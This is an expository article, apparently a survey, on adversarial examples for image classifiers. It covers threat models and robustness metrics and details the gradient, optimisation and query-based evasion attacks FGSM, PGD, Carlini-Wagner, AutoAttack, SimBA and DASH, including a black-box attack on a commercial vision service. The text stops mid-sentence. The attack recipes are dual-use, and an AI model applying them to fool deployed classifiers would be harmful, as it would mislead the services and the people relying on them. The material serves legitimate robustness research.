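# Imperceptible adversarial examples: evading a classifier from a randomly drawn input

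## The attacker's two constraints and the score used to measure robustness

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known kind, an attacker starts with a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The classifier then gives the photograph a different label. Researchers have studied such changes extensively since 2014, partly because they show how little a neural network's image processing resembles human sight, and partly because someone might use them to attack a deployed system. Most of this research places two constraints on the attacker. The photograph is drawn at random from the data, so the attacker can't choose it, and the change must be invisible.

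A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The loss L(x, y) is a number that is small when the classifier gives the true label y a high probability and grows as that probability shrinks. Training adjusts the classifier's internal parameters to lower the average loss over a set of labelled examples. Engineers then evaluate the classifier on a test set, which contains labelled examples from the same source that they kept out of training. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. It is a good enough guide to performance in use as long as the inputs still come from that source.

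An attacker breaks that condition. The attack comes after training, when the parameters are fixed, unlike poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack), such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, warn that security researchers also use "targeted" for an attack on a particular user or service.

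### Five sets of permitted actions

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted what an attacker may submit into five sets. An animal classifier and a photograph from its test set of one tabby cat asleep on a windowsill can illustrate how the sets differ.

The strictest set of constraints on the attacker is *indistinguishable perturbation*. The attacker is given a randomly drawn photograph and must alter it so that a person comparing it with the original cannot tell them apart. The attacker may slightly change the brightness of every pixel but may not add a visible speck. In practice, indistinguishability can be a matter of degree, since some attacks benefit from being harder to spot without needing to be perfectly hidden.

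A *content-preserving perturbation* does not have to be invisible. The attacker must still start from the given photograph, and the result must still clearly show the same cat, but the attacker may crop the picture, tint it green or draw a line across it.

Under *non-suspicious input*, the attacker doesn't have to start from the tabby or any other given picture. They can submit any picture, whether taken with a camera or built from scratch, as long as a person would accept it as a real input.

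With *content-constrained input*, the attacker's input must have a certain content but need not be plausible. For example, a picture must show a cat, but it can be any cat, and the picture can be upside down, pasted onto a chequerboard or surrounded by text. Spam fits this constraint because the sender can write anything as long as the advertisement reaches the reader. Malware does too, and its "content" is the harmful thing the program does.

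*Unconstrained input* drops everything that was left. Coloured static is as good as a photograph if it produces the label the attacker wants.

The list runs roughly from tight to loose, but each set does not always contain the one before it. A green tabby with a line through its face satisfies the content-preserving rule but looks suspicious, while a convincing photograph of an empty windowsill satisfies the non-suspicious rule but does not preserve the content. The other four attackers may, however, do anything the first may do, and more. A defence against invisible changes is therefore not guaranteed to work against the looser sets, where Gilmer and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly operate. Yet nearly every defence paper in their survey assumed an attacker who starts from a randomly drawn input and can change it only slightly.

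### Measuring the size of a change

No formula settles whether a person would notice a change, so researchers put a limit on its size instead. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of d numbers that the attacker adds to the d values of the original image. Two measures of its size, or norms, dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \delta_i^2}$$

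The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so it combines the changes across the whole image. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker's change may have. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

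Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why budgets appear as fractions of 255. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, so each value can change by up to eight levels in either direction. On ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs in a thousand classes, the usual budget is 4/255.

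If each of an image's d values changes by the same amount c, the L2 norm is c√d, which allows conversion between the two norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 norm of 0.0314 × 55.4, or about 1.74. An ImageNet image at the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of 4/255 to every value has an L2 norm of 0.0157 × 388, or about 6.1. The second norm is three and a half times as large, although each value changes by only half as much. An L2 norm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the image size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", accounted for image size by dividing the L2 norm by √d, which gives a typical change per value.

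Every perturbation within the L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74, but some perturbations within that L2 budget exceed the L-infinity limit. For example, turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which gives an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73, but an L-infinity norm of 1, about 32 times the limit. The two budgets therefore describe different attackers even when one is converted from the other. Neither norm closely matches how visible a change is, since a sideways shift of one pixel is subtle but, for most images, large in both norms.

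### Robust risk and the three accuracies

Once the budget is fixed, the score follows from a formula that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made the centre of its analysis. Let D be the distribution from which inputs and their true labels come. The robust risk of a classifier is

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

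For a photograph x with true label y, the inner part of the formula is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. The formula then averages this worst-case loss over randomly drawn photographs.

The position of the maximum determines how strong the attacker is. When it is inside the average, the attacker computes a new perturbation for each photograph after seeing both the photograph and the finished classifier. If it were outside the average, the attacker would have to find one pattern to add to every photograph, which is harder, so the risk would be the same or lower. If a second maximum replaced the average, the attacker would choose the photograph too. With each error counted as 1 and each correct answer as 0, one photograph that the attacker could get misclassified would then be enough to give the classifier the worst possible score.

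When errors are counted this way, the robust risk is the probability that a random input lies within ε of a point that the classifier gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues stress that this is an expectation and gives no guarantee about the worst input. The robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk, or the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Suppose a classifier labels 9,400 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and for 5,000 of those no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. Its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 50%.

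Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker is always allowed to leave the picture unchanged. But a classifier with higher clean accuracy can have lower robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, lists both scores. Its L-infinity table for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, includes two classifiers of the same architecture from one conference paper. The first has a clean accuracy of 70.25% and a robust accuracy of 27.16%, and the second has 60.64% and 29.33%. The second is almost ten points less accurate on ordinary pictures and about two points more accurate under attack, so which is better depends on how often attacks occur.

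Robust accuracy also depends on the budget, ε. Instead of fixing the budget, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that makes the classifier assign a chosen wrong label to a given picture. If the smallest such perturbation over all wrong labels is larger than ε, the picture counts as robust at ε. Robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy when ε is zero and falls as ε grows, so a single published score is one point on a curve. Biggio and Roli recommend comparing whole curves. They sketch two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross, so that the one that performs better without an attack performs worse under a strong attack.

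Measuring robust accuracy exactly requires finding the worst perturbation for each picture, which is rarely possible for a neural network. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Evaluators instead run an attack, an algorithm that searches for a damaging perturbation, and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. If the attack misses a perturbation that exists, they wrongly count the picture as robust. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can overestimate it substantially.

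Certified accuracy approaches the true figure from below. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. If the method of proof is too blunt to cover a picture that is in fact robust, that picture goes uncounted. In the example above, an attack might change the answer on 3,900 of the 9,400 pictures and a proof might cover 3,500. The measured robust accuracy would be 55% and the certified accuracy 35%, with the true value of 50% somewhere in between and unknown to everyone involved. For one classifier and one budget the order is always the same:

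certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under a particular attack ≤ clean accuracy

### What the attacker knows

The worst perturbation depends on the exact classifier, so an attacker who knows more about the classifier can get closer to finding it. Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features the classifier uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four and can compute how a small change in any pixel affects the loss. Evaluations of robust accuracy rely on white-box attacks because they are the hardest test of the classifier.

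A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, or work on a substitute classifier, called a surrogate. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) describe how to build one in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data, has the target label it if possible, trains the surrogate on those labels and attacks it with full knowledge of how it works. The resulting perturbation is useful only if it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Biggio and Roli use the term gray-box for an attacker who knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the parameters. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used the same three categories (white-box, gray-box and black-box) in a 2025 presentation. Biggio and Roli also doubt that a black-box attacker ever knows nothing about the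 target. For example, anyone attacking an image classifier knows that it takes pixels as input, and that if it distinguishes between animals, its training data must have included pictures of animals.

### Where the two constraints came from

Biggio and Roli trace the field to work on spam filters in 2004, ten years before the image work that made it famous. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled a spammer who incurs a cost for each change to a message, looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets past the filter, and gives up if the cost exceeds the gain. They already averaged the payoffs over a test set. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Biggio and colleagues, in work that first appeared in 2013, used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files, changing each file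 step by step to make the classifier more likely to label it harmless while keeping it within a maximum distance of the original. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that fewer than ten added keywords were enough to evade a linear detector. In all of these cases, the attacker started from their own spam or malware, and the limit on the change reflected its cost or the need to keep the message readable and the program working. Szegedy and colleagues, at the end of 2013, changed both the starting point and the limit. They displayed randomly chosen pictures, changed them by amounts that were hard to see, and reported success on every sample they tried. They were studying the odd behaviour of neural networks near ordinary inputs and, as Gilmer and colleagues observe, gave no security motive. The random starting point and the imperceptible change entered the image literature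 as features of that experiment, and defence papers only later adopted them as a description of an attacker.

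## Attacking an undefended image classifier

An undefended classifier is trained only for accuracy on clean images. To make it mislabel a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker has to choose all 3,072 values of the perturbation δ, and nearly all choices leave the label unchanged. The attacker can still quickly find one that changes the label. Working through a simple classifier by hand shows how.

### A linear classifier with 3,072 weights

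A linear classifier that separates cats from dogs multiplies each of the picture's d values by a fixed weight and adds up the products. If the sum, called the score, is positive, the label is "cat", and if it is negative, the label is "dog". Adding δ to the picture changes the score by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\delta_i$$

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε lowers the score most by moving every pixel value by the full ε, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each value then lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. At the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.0314, each value lowers the score by only about 0.00157, but all 3,072 values together lower it by 4.8. A cat picture with a score of 3 drops to −1.8 and is classified as a dog.

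Now suppose the attacker also moves every value by 8/255 but tosses a coin for each direction. The contributions have the same size as before, but roughly half of them raise the score and half lower it, so on average they cancel. What remains is the leftover of a random sum. Independent variances add, so with weights of size m the variance of the sum is d(εm)², and its standard deviation is √d·εm. Here that is 0.00157 × 55.4, or about 0.09. The worst perturbation moves the score by d·εm, and dividing one by the other gives

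$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon m}{\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon m} = \sqrt{d}$$

The ratio is 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels. The two perturbations have equal L-infinity norms and equal L2 norms. An engineer who tested this classifier with random noise would see the score barely change and might conclude that the classifier was safe.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, the change in the score grows with the number of pixels. They tested this on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of digits. At a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Changes of this size are easy to see, although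 people can still read the digits.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not linear, but an attacker can treat it as linear close to a given picture. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ₓL(x, y), is a list of d numbers, one for each value in the picture, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. For a small δ,

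$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \delta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the linear classifier again, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best perturbation has the same form as well, and Goodfellow and colleagues named the result the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The attacker then clips the values of x′ to between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

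The method maximizes a linear approximation of the loss under an L-infinity budget and takes one forward and one backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's label for an ImageNet photograph with a step about as large as the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store. On CIFAR-10 they raised a network's error rate to 87%, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. The CIFAR-10 budget was 0.1 on rescaled data, so it isn't directly comparable to 8/255.

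The approximation holds only near the picture. If the slope of the loss changes between x and x′, a single step of full length can overshoot, or push many pixels in a direction that no longer helps. This hinders an attacker who wants a specific label far more than one who will accept any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network had labelled correctly, searching for the smallest ε that worked on each. They got some wrong label every time, at an average ε of 0.004, or about one level out of 255. The method succeeded on only 2% of the photographs when the target label was chosen at random, and on none when the target was the label hardest to reach.

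Researchers disagree about how linear these networks are. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from 1,000 test pictures to their adversarial versions and found that the network's raw score for the target label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network's behaviour switches from one linear piece to the next, and reports that the path from a picture to its gradient-sign version crosses many such pieces, typically more than a path in a random direction. It concludes that the key assumption of Goodfellow and colleagues is false. The two findings can both be right if neighbouring pieces slope in similar directions. The one-step attack only needs most of the gradient's signs to stay the same along the path, even if the path crosses many linear pieces. Why networks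 make such errors so close to ordinary pictures is a separate question, discussed in the case of the two spheres.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy for overshooting is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Carlini and Wagner credit Kurakin and colleagues with this refinement. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* added a random start and made the combination, projected gradient descent or PGD, its main attack. The attacker begins at a point x⁰ drawn uniformly from all the pictures within ε of the original and repeats

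$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. For example, if a colour value is 100 out of 255 in the original image and the budget is 8 levels, the value may lie anywhere from 92 to 108. With a step of 2 and a random start at 103, three upward steps take it to 105, 107 and then 108, because the projection cuts 109 back. If the gradient later changes sign, the value comes down again, which is a correction the one-step method cannot make.

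PGD increases the true loss within the budget, but it could get stuck at a local peak, where every small step lowers the loss although a higher peak exists elsewhere. To test how much this matters, the 2017 paper restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. The searches ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points within the budget, yet the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no outliers. Some of the final perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original picture, which the one-step method's perturbations never do. The paper conjectures that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD. It acknowledges that isolated higher peaks may exist, and a test on a few pictures could not rule them out.

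Later work on defended networks gives some reason for caution. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports, in its appendix on random restarts, a robust accuracy of 57.4% for a defended CIFAR-10 network under a standard attack. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered this only to 57.2%. When an outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9%, though a little of the drop could be chance because he used a subset of 1,000 test images. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which uses newer network designs, reports higher success rates for PGD with three restarts on every dataset it tested.

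PGD has other weaknesses. The attacker must choose the step size and the number of steps, and a poor choice makes the classifier look more robust than it is. The method also stalls wherever the gradient is zero or too small for the computer to represent. Because the maximum perturbation size ε is fixed in advance, a successful run shows that some perturbation within that limit causes a misclassification, but not how small such a perturbation could be.

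### The smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

Szegedy and colleagues had asked for the smallest perturbation from the beginning, and Carlini and Wagner rebuilt their search. The attacker picks a target label t and looks for the δ that minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Zᵢ is the network's raw score, or logit, for label i, before the final layer turns the scores into probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far the target label's score is below the highest score among the other labels. With κ set to 0, the second term reaches zero once the two scores are equal, and after that only the size of the change matters. A larger κ makes the attacker continue until the target's score is higher by κ.

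The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the image hardly changes and the label stays the same. If it is too large, the attack reaches the target label with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for the smallest c that works, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 small steps each. They keep the pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjusting w instead of the pixel. At the end they round every value to a whole level out of 255 and repair the result if the rounding has undone the attack, which can happen because some of their perturbations are smaller than the rounding.

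Using logits instead of probabilities mattered more than any other choice. When a network is nearly certain of its answer, a small change to the picture barely changes the probabilities. For one objective based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original picture and one half near the adversarial one. A c large enough to start the search is then about a million times too large by the end. The worst of the seven objectives they compared produced perturbations three times as large as the best.

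Their L-infinity version penalizes every entry of δ above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% each time the search succeeds. Penalizing the L-infinity norm directly makes little progress, because it reduces only the largest entry while another grows, and then the two swap roles.

The results below come from a small CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 80% and from Inception v3. Each cell gives the success rate and the average size of the successful perturbations, on a scale where the values run from 0 to 1.

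| Attack and norm | CIFAR-10, random target | ImageNet, random target | ImageNet, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, L-infinity | 51%, 0.029 | 2%, 0.064 | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign, L-infinity | 100%, 0.014 | 99%, 0.01 | 98%, 0.03 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 100%, 0.013 | 100%, 0.006 | 100%, 0.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100%, 0.33 | 100%, 0.96 | 100%, 2.22 |

On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.013 is just over three levels out of 255, less than half the usual budget. Dividing the L2 norms by √d gives a typical change of 1.5 levels per value on CIFAR-10 and about half a level on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner report that they could make the classifier give an ImageNet photograph any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. Repeated gradient-sign steps come close to their L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10 but need up to three times the change on ImageNet. Much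 of the gain over the one-step method therefore comes from taking more steps.

These figures also show that a random starting point barely restricts a white-box attacker facing an undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner attacked either unselected test images or all those that the network had labelled correctly, and they succeeded on every one, so an attacker free to choose the image could hardly have done better.

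The attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than the earlier L2 attacks, although no run took more than a few minutes per picture. It is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, because gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner suggest trying several random starting points. When κ is 0, the altered picture lies just across the boundary between two labels, so compressing it or passing it to a different network can easily undo the error.

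Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%. They found that distillation made the logits roughly a hundred times larger. This made the network's probabilities so extreme that the computer rounded most gradients to zero, and the earlier attacks failed. Their own attacks, which work on the logits, succeeded on every picture. Distillation had not removed the adversarial examples, and the low success rate reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks.

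### AutoAttack and the problem of settings

An evaluator using these attacks must choose a step size, a number of steps, a loss and a number of restarts. People who evaluate their own defence have little incentive to search for the settings that do it the most damage. Croce and Hein addressed this in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) with AutoAttack, a test that runs four attacks and requires no tuning for each new model. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

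The first component is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps. When the loss stops rising fast enough, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for training.

The second is APGD with a different loss. Cross-entropy gives almost no gradient when a network is extremely confident, as with the distilled networks. Croce and Hein replaced it with the difference of logits ratio,

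$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{Z_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a hundred leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network cannot hide its gradient simply by inflating its scores.

The third, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of working within a fixed size limit. At each step it approximates the boundary between two labels as a flat surface, moves to the nearest point on it while staying close to the original picture, and moves back slightly towards the original after crossing. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) adds random restarts that begin at half the distance of the best perturbation found so far, to search for a smaller one.

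The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random places in the image and keeps each change that brings the classifier closer to an error. It is included for networks whose gradients are useless to the other three attacks.

The components fail for different reasons, so a defence that defeats one of them often fails against another. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than fifty published models, and in all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten points. Fixed settings also make scores from different papers comparable, and RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. But no fixed set of attacks can cover every defence, and researchers still design attacks for particular ones, as in the ICLR 2018 case. An evaluator doesn't need AutoAttack for an undefended network, because a few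 dozen steps of PGD succeed on almost every picture.

### Attacking without access to the model

All of these attacks except Square Attack require the gradient, which someone attacking a commercial service doesn't have. They can instead compute the perturbation on a surrogate network and hope it transfers. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer with their linear argument. Networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, and a perturbation only needs to point in roughly the same direction as the target's gradient, so a perturbation made for one network will often work on another. They trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starting parameters and combined their predictions by vote. Perturbations designed against all twelve gave the group an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations designed against one network gave it 87.9%.

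Networks often give the same wrong answer as well. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure fell to 54.3% when the deep network was compared with a very different classifier, one that responds strongly only to inputs near its stored patterns. These conditions favour transfer because the pictures are simple, the changes are large enough to see, and the networks mostly share a design. Transfer is likely to be less successful when the attacker can make only small changes and doesn't know the target's design.

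The other option is to query the target itself. Services often return a confidence for each label, and an attacker can use it to tell whether a change has helped. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, reduced this to a procedure of fewer than twenty lines of code, called SimBA:

1. Choose a set of directions at right angles to one another, such as "one colour value of one pixel", and a step size s.
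2. Pick a direction at random that has not come up before.
3. Add a step of size s in that direction and query the classifier. If the probability of the true label has dropped, keep the change.
4. If it has not, subtract the step instead and query again. Keep this change if the probability has dropped, and otherwise leave the picture as it was.
5. Repeat from the second step until the label changes or the queries run out.

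Because the directions are at right angles to each other, no step can cancel an earlier one. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total change after T steps of size s has an L2 norm of at most s√T. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 400 accepted steps give a norm of 4. Halving the step size would allow four times as many steps within the same norm.

They also tried a second set of directions, gentle wave patterns that spread over the whole picture, taken from the discrete cosine transform that JPEG compression uses. Adding or subtracting a wave lowered the true label's probability for 98% of the waves they sampled, compared with 73% of the single-pixel directions. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with any wrong label counting as a success, they compared both versions with earlier attacks on ResNet-50, another common network:

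| Attack | What the attacker sees | Average queries | Average L2 norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | label only | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| QL attack | confidences | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits-TD | confidences | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA, single pixels | confidences | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA, wave patterns | confidences | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

The boundary attack's 100% success rate is guaranteed, because it starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and moves gradually towards the original. It sees only the label, so its query count can't be fairly compared with the others. A few photographs that need many queries raise SimBA's averages above what a typical photograph needs. The medians were 944 queries for single pixels and 582 for waves. The wave version is faster but succeeds slightly less often, because for some photographs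 no combination of gentle waves fools the classifier.

With random target labels, single-pixel SimBA needed an average of 7,899 queries for an ImageNet photograph, but only 322 for a CIFAR-10 picture. The average L2 norm of its changes on CIFAR-10 was 2.04, about six times the 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed with full access, although the two attacks faced different networks. The black-box attacker therefore needs more visible changes as well as queries. Each step of the single-pixel version also changes a colour value by 0.2, or 51 levels out of 255, so a single step exceeds the usual L-infinity budget. A network that scored well under an L-infinity test could still be vulnerable to this L2 attack.

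Guo and colleagues then attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that lists what it finds in a picture, without knowing anything about its internals. They aimed to remove the top three labels from each of 50 random pictures and succeeded on about 70% of them within 5,000 queries, which would cost $7.50 a picture at the service's price of $1.50 per thousand. An earlier attack reached 25% with the same number of queries. In one example, the attack replaced labels for camera equipment with labels for guns. The attackers kept the research setting's two constraints, an imperceptible change and a randomly drawn picture, although the service has no original to compare the altered picture with, and a customer who wants a false label could upload any picture.

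### Comparing the attacks themselves

An evaluator has to decide which attack to trust, and which implementation of it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, a benchmark that ran 102 attacks against nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some of them defended. Every attack had the same limit on forward and backward passes, and the benchmark kept the best perturbation each attack found, even if it was not the last.

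The score, called optimality, uses the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. For each network, AttackBench records the lowest robust accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget. It then measures the area between the curve of these minimums and a single attack's curve, and rescales it so that an attack that matches the minimum at every budget scores 100%. Because the score compares attacks only with each other, a high score means that an attack is close to the best known result, but it doesn't show how close that result is to the true worst case.

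A handful of attacks did consistently well, including APGD, the method behind two of AutoAttack's components. But APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 as implemented in one software library, AdvLib, and 26% in another, ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to small details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. The name of an attack in a paper is therefore weak evidence of how hard the test was. Some other implementations crashed, but an attack that runs normally and misses most of the perturbations it should find is worse, because the evaluator has no sign that anything went wrong.

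### Adding visual quality to the objective

Every attack so far uses a norm to approximate what a person would notice. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure of visual similarity, SSIM, to the objective. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and gives identical pictures the top score, which is 100 on the scale the paper reports. The section on human observers covers how well such measures track human sight.

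DASH runs ten existing attacks on a picture, including the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and FAB, and takes a weighted average of the ten altered pictures and the unaltered one. The average becomes the input to a second stage with its own weights, and then to a third. The attacker learns the weights by gradient descent on

$$1.3\cdot p_y(x') + 1.0\cdot\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')\big)$$

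where p_y(x′) is the classifier's confidence in the true label and SSIM runs from 0 to 1. The search covers a few dozen weights instead of thousands of pixels, and an attacker can reuse the weights on new pictures.

Nafi and colleagues tested DASH mainly on defended networks, saying that existing attacks easily break standard ones. On one defended CIFAR-100 network, DASH succeeded on 99.8% of pictures with an SSIM of 94.4, averaged over tests with and without several methods of cleaning the picture before classification. AdvAD, a recent attack designed for visual quality, succeeded on 79.1% with an SSIM of 83.2. Without cleaning, DASH and Carlini-Wagner, an attack from 2016, both succeeded on every picture, with almost identical SSIM scores of 94.4. JPEG compression cut Carlini-Wagner's success to 87.7%, and the strongest cleaning method cut it to 57.7%, while DASH stayed above 99%. This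 may be because Carlini-Wagner stops just across the boundary, while DASH keeps lowering the true label's confidence after the label has changed. DASH's perturbations also transferred better, changing the labels of two other defended networks on about 90% and 80% of pictures, compared with 51% and 56% for Carlini-Wagner.

Adding a second stage raised the average success rate from 51.9% to 99.5%. Nafi and colleagues credit the second stage with helping the search escape poor local solutions. Part of the increase may simply come from larger changes to the image. The L-infinity attacks in the mix have a budget of 7/255, and if that limit applies separately to each stage's input, two stages can change the original by up to twice as much as one. The fall in SSIM from 98.5 to 94.6 would be consistent with that.

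A smaller experiment combined four query attacks in the same way against two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. DASH succeeded on 97.8% and 98.2% of pictures, while the best single attack reached 95.3% and 95.9%.

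## Two concentric spheres: why random inputs lie close to errors

An accurate classifier labels nearly every photograph correctly, yet nearly every photograph is a tiny distance from an image that the classifier gets wrong. These facts are hard to reconcile for real images because nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied them on an artificial problem with a simple, exact distribution in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as "Adversarial Spheres".

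Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, with n = 500 in the main experiments. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, evenly spread over each surface. The classifier's task is to identify which sphere a point is on. Someone who knew how the points were generated could do this perfectly by checking whether the distance to the centre is more than 1.15, but the networks learned only from labelled points.

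### Errors too rare to find at random

The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 50 million points. It made no errors when Gilmer and colleagues tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then searched for errors using PGD with a different projection, which rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre after every step. This kept the point on its original sphere, so its true label never changed and every point the attack reached was one that the data could have contained. The attack still found errors, which ruled out, for this problem, the popular explanation that adversarial examples exist only outside the region the data come from.

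Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18. That is small compared with the distance between two random points on this sphere, which is usually about √2, or 1.41. Even the closest pair among 10,000 was 1.25 apart. But 0.18 is more than half the gap between the spheres, which is 0.3. People don't view these points as they would images, so distance has to substitute for visibility.

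An attacker who submitted unmodified random inputs would need millions of tries to find an error in this network, but only about 17 against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% clean accuracy. The spheres are therefore an unusually good case for the research setting, because a small perturbation produces errors that the attacker couldn't practically find by random guessing.

The effect depends on the dimension. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors, although some may have existed. The average distance settled at about 0.7 with 100 dimensions and at 0.18 with 500.

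A simpler network shows how a classifier can be wrong in so many places and almost never err. Its single hidden layer squares its inputs, and after a rotation of the axes its decision comes down to comparing

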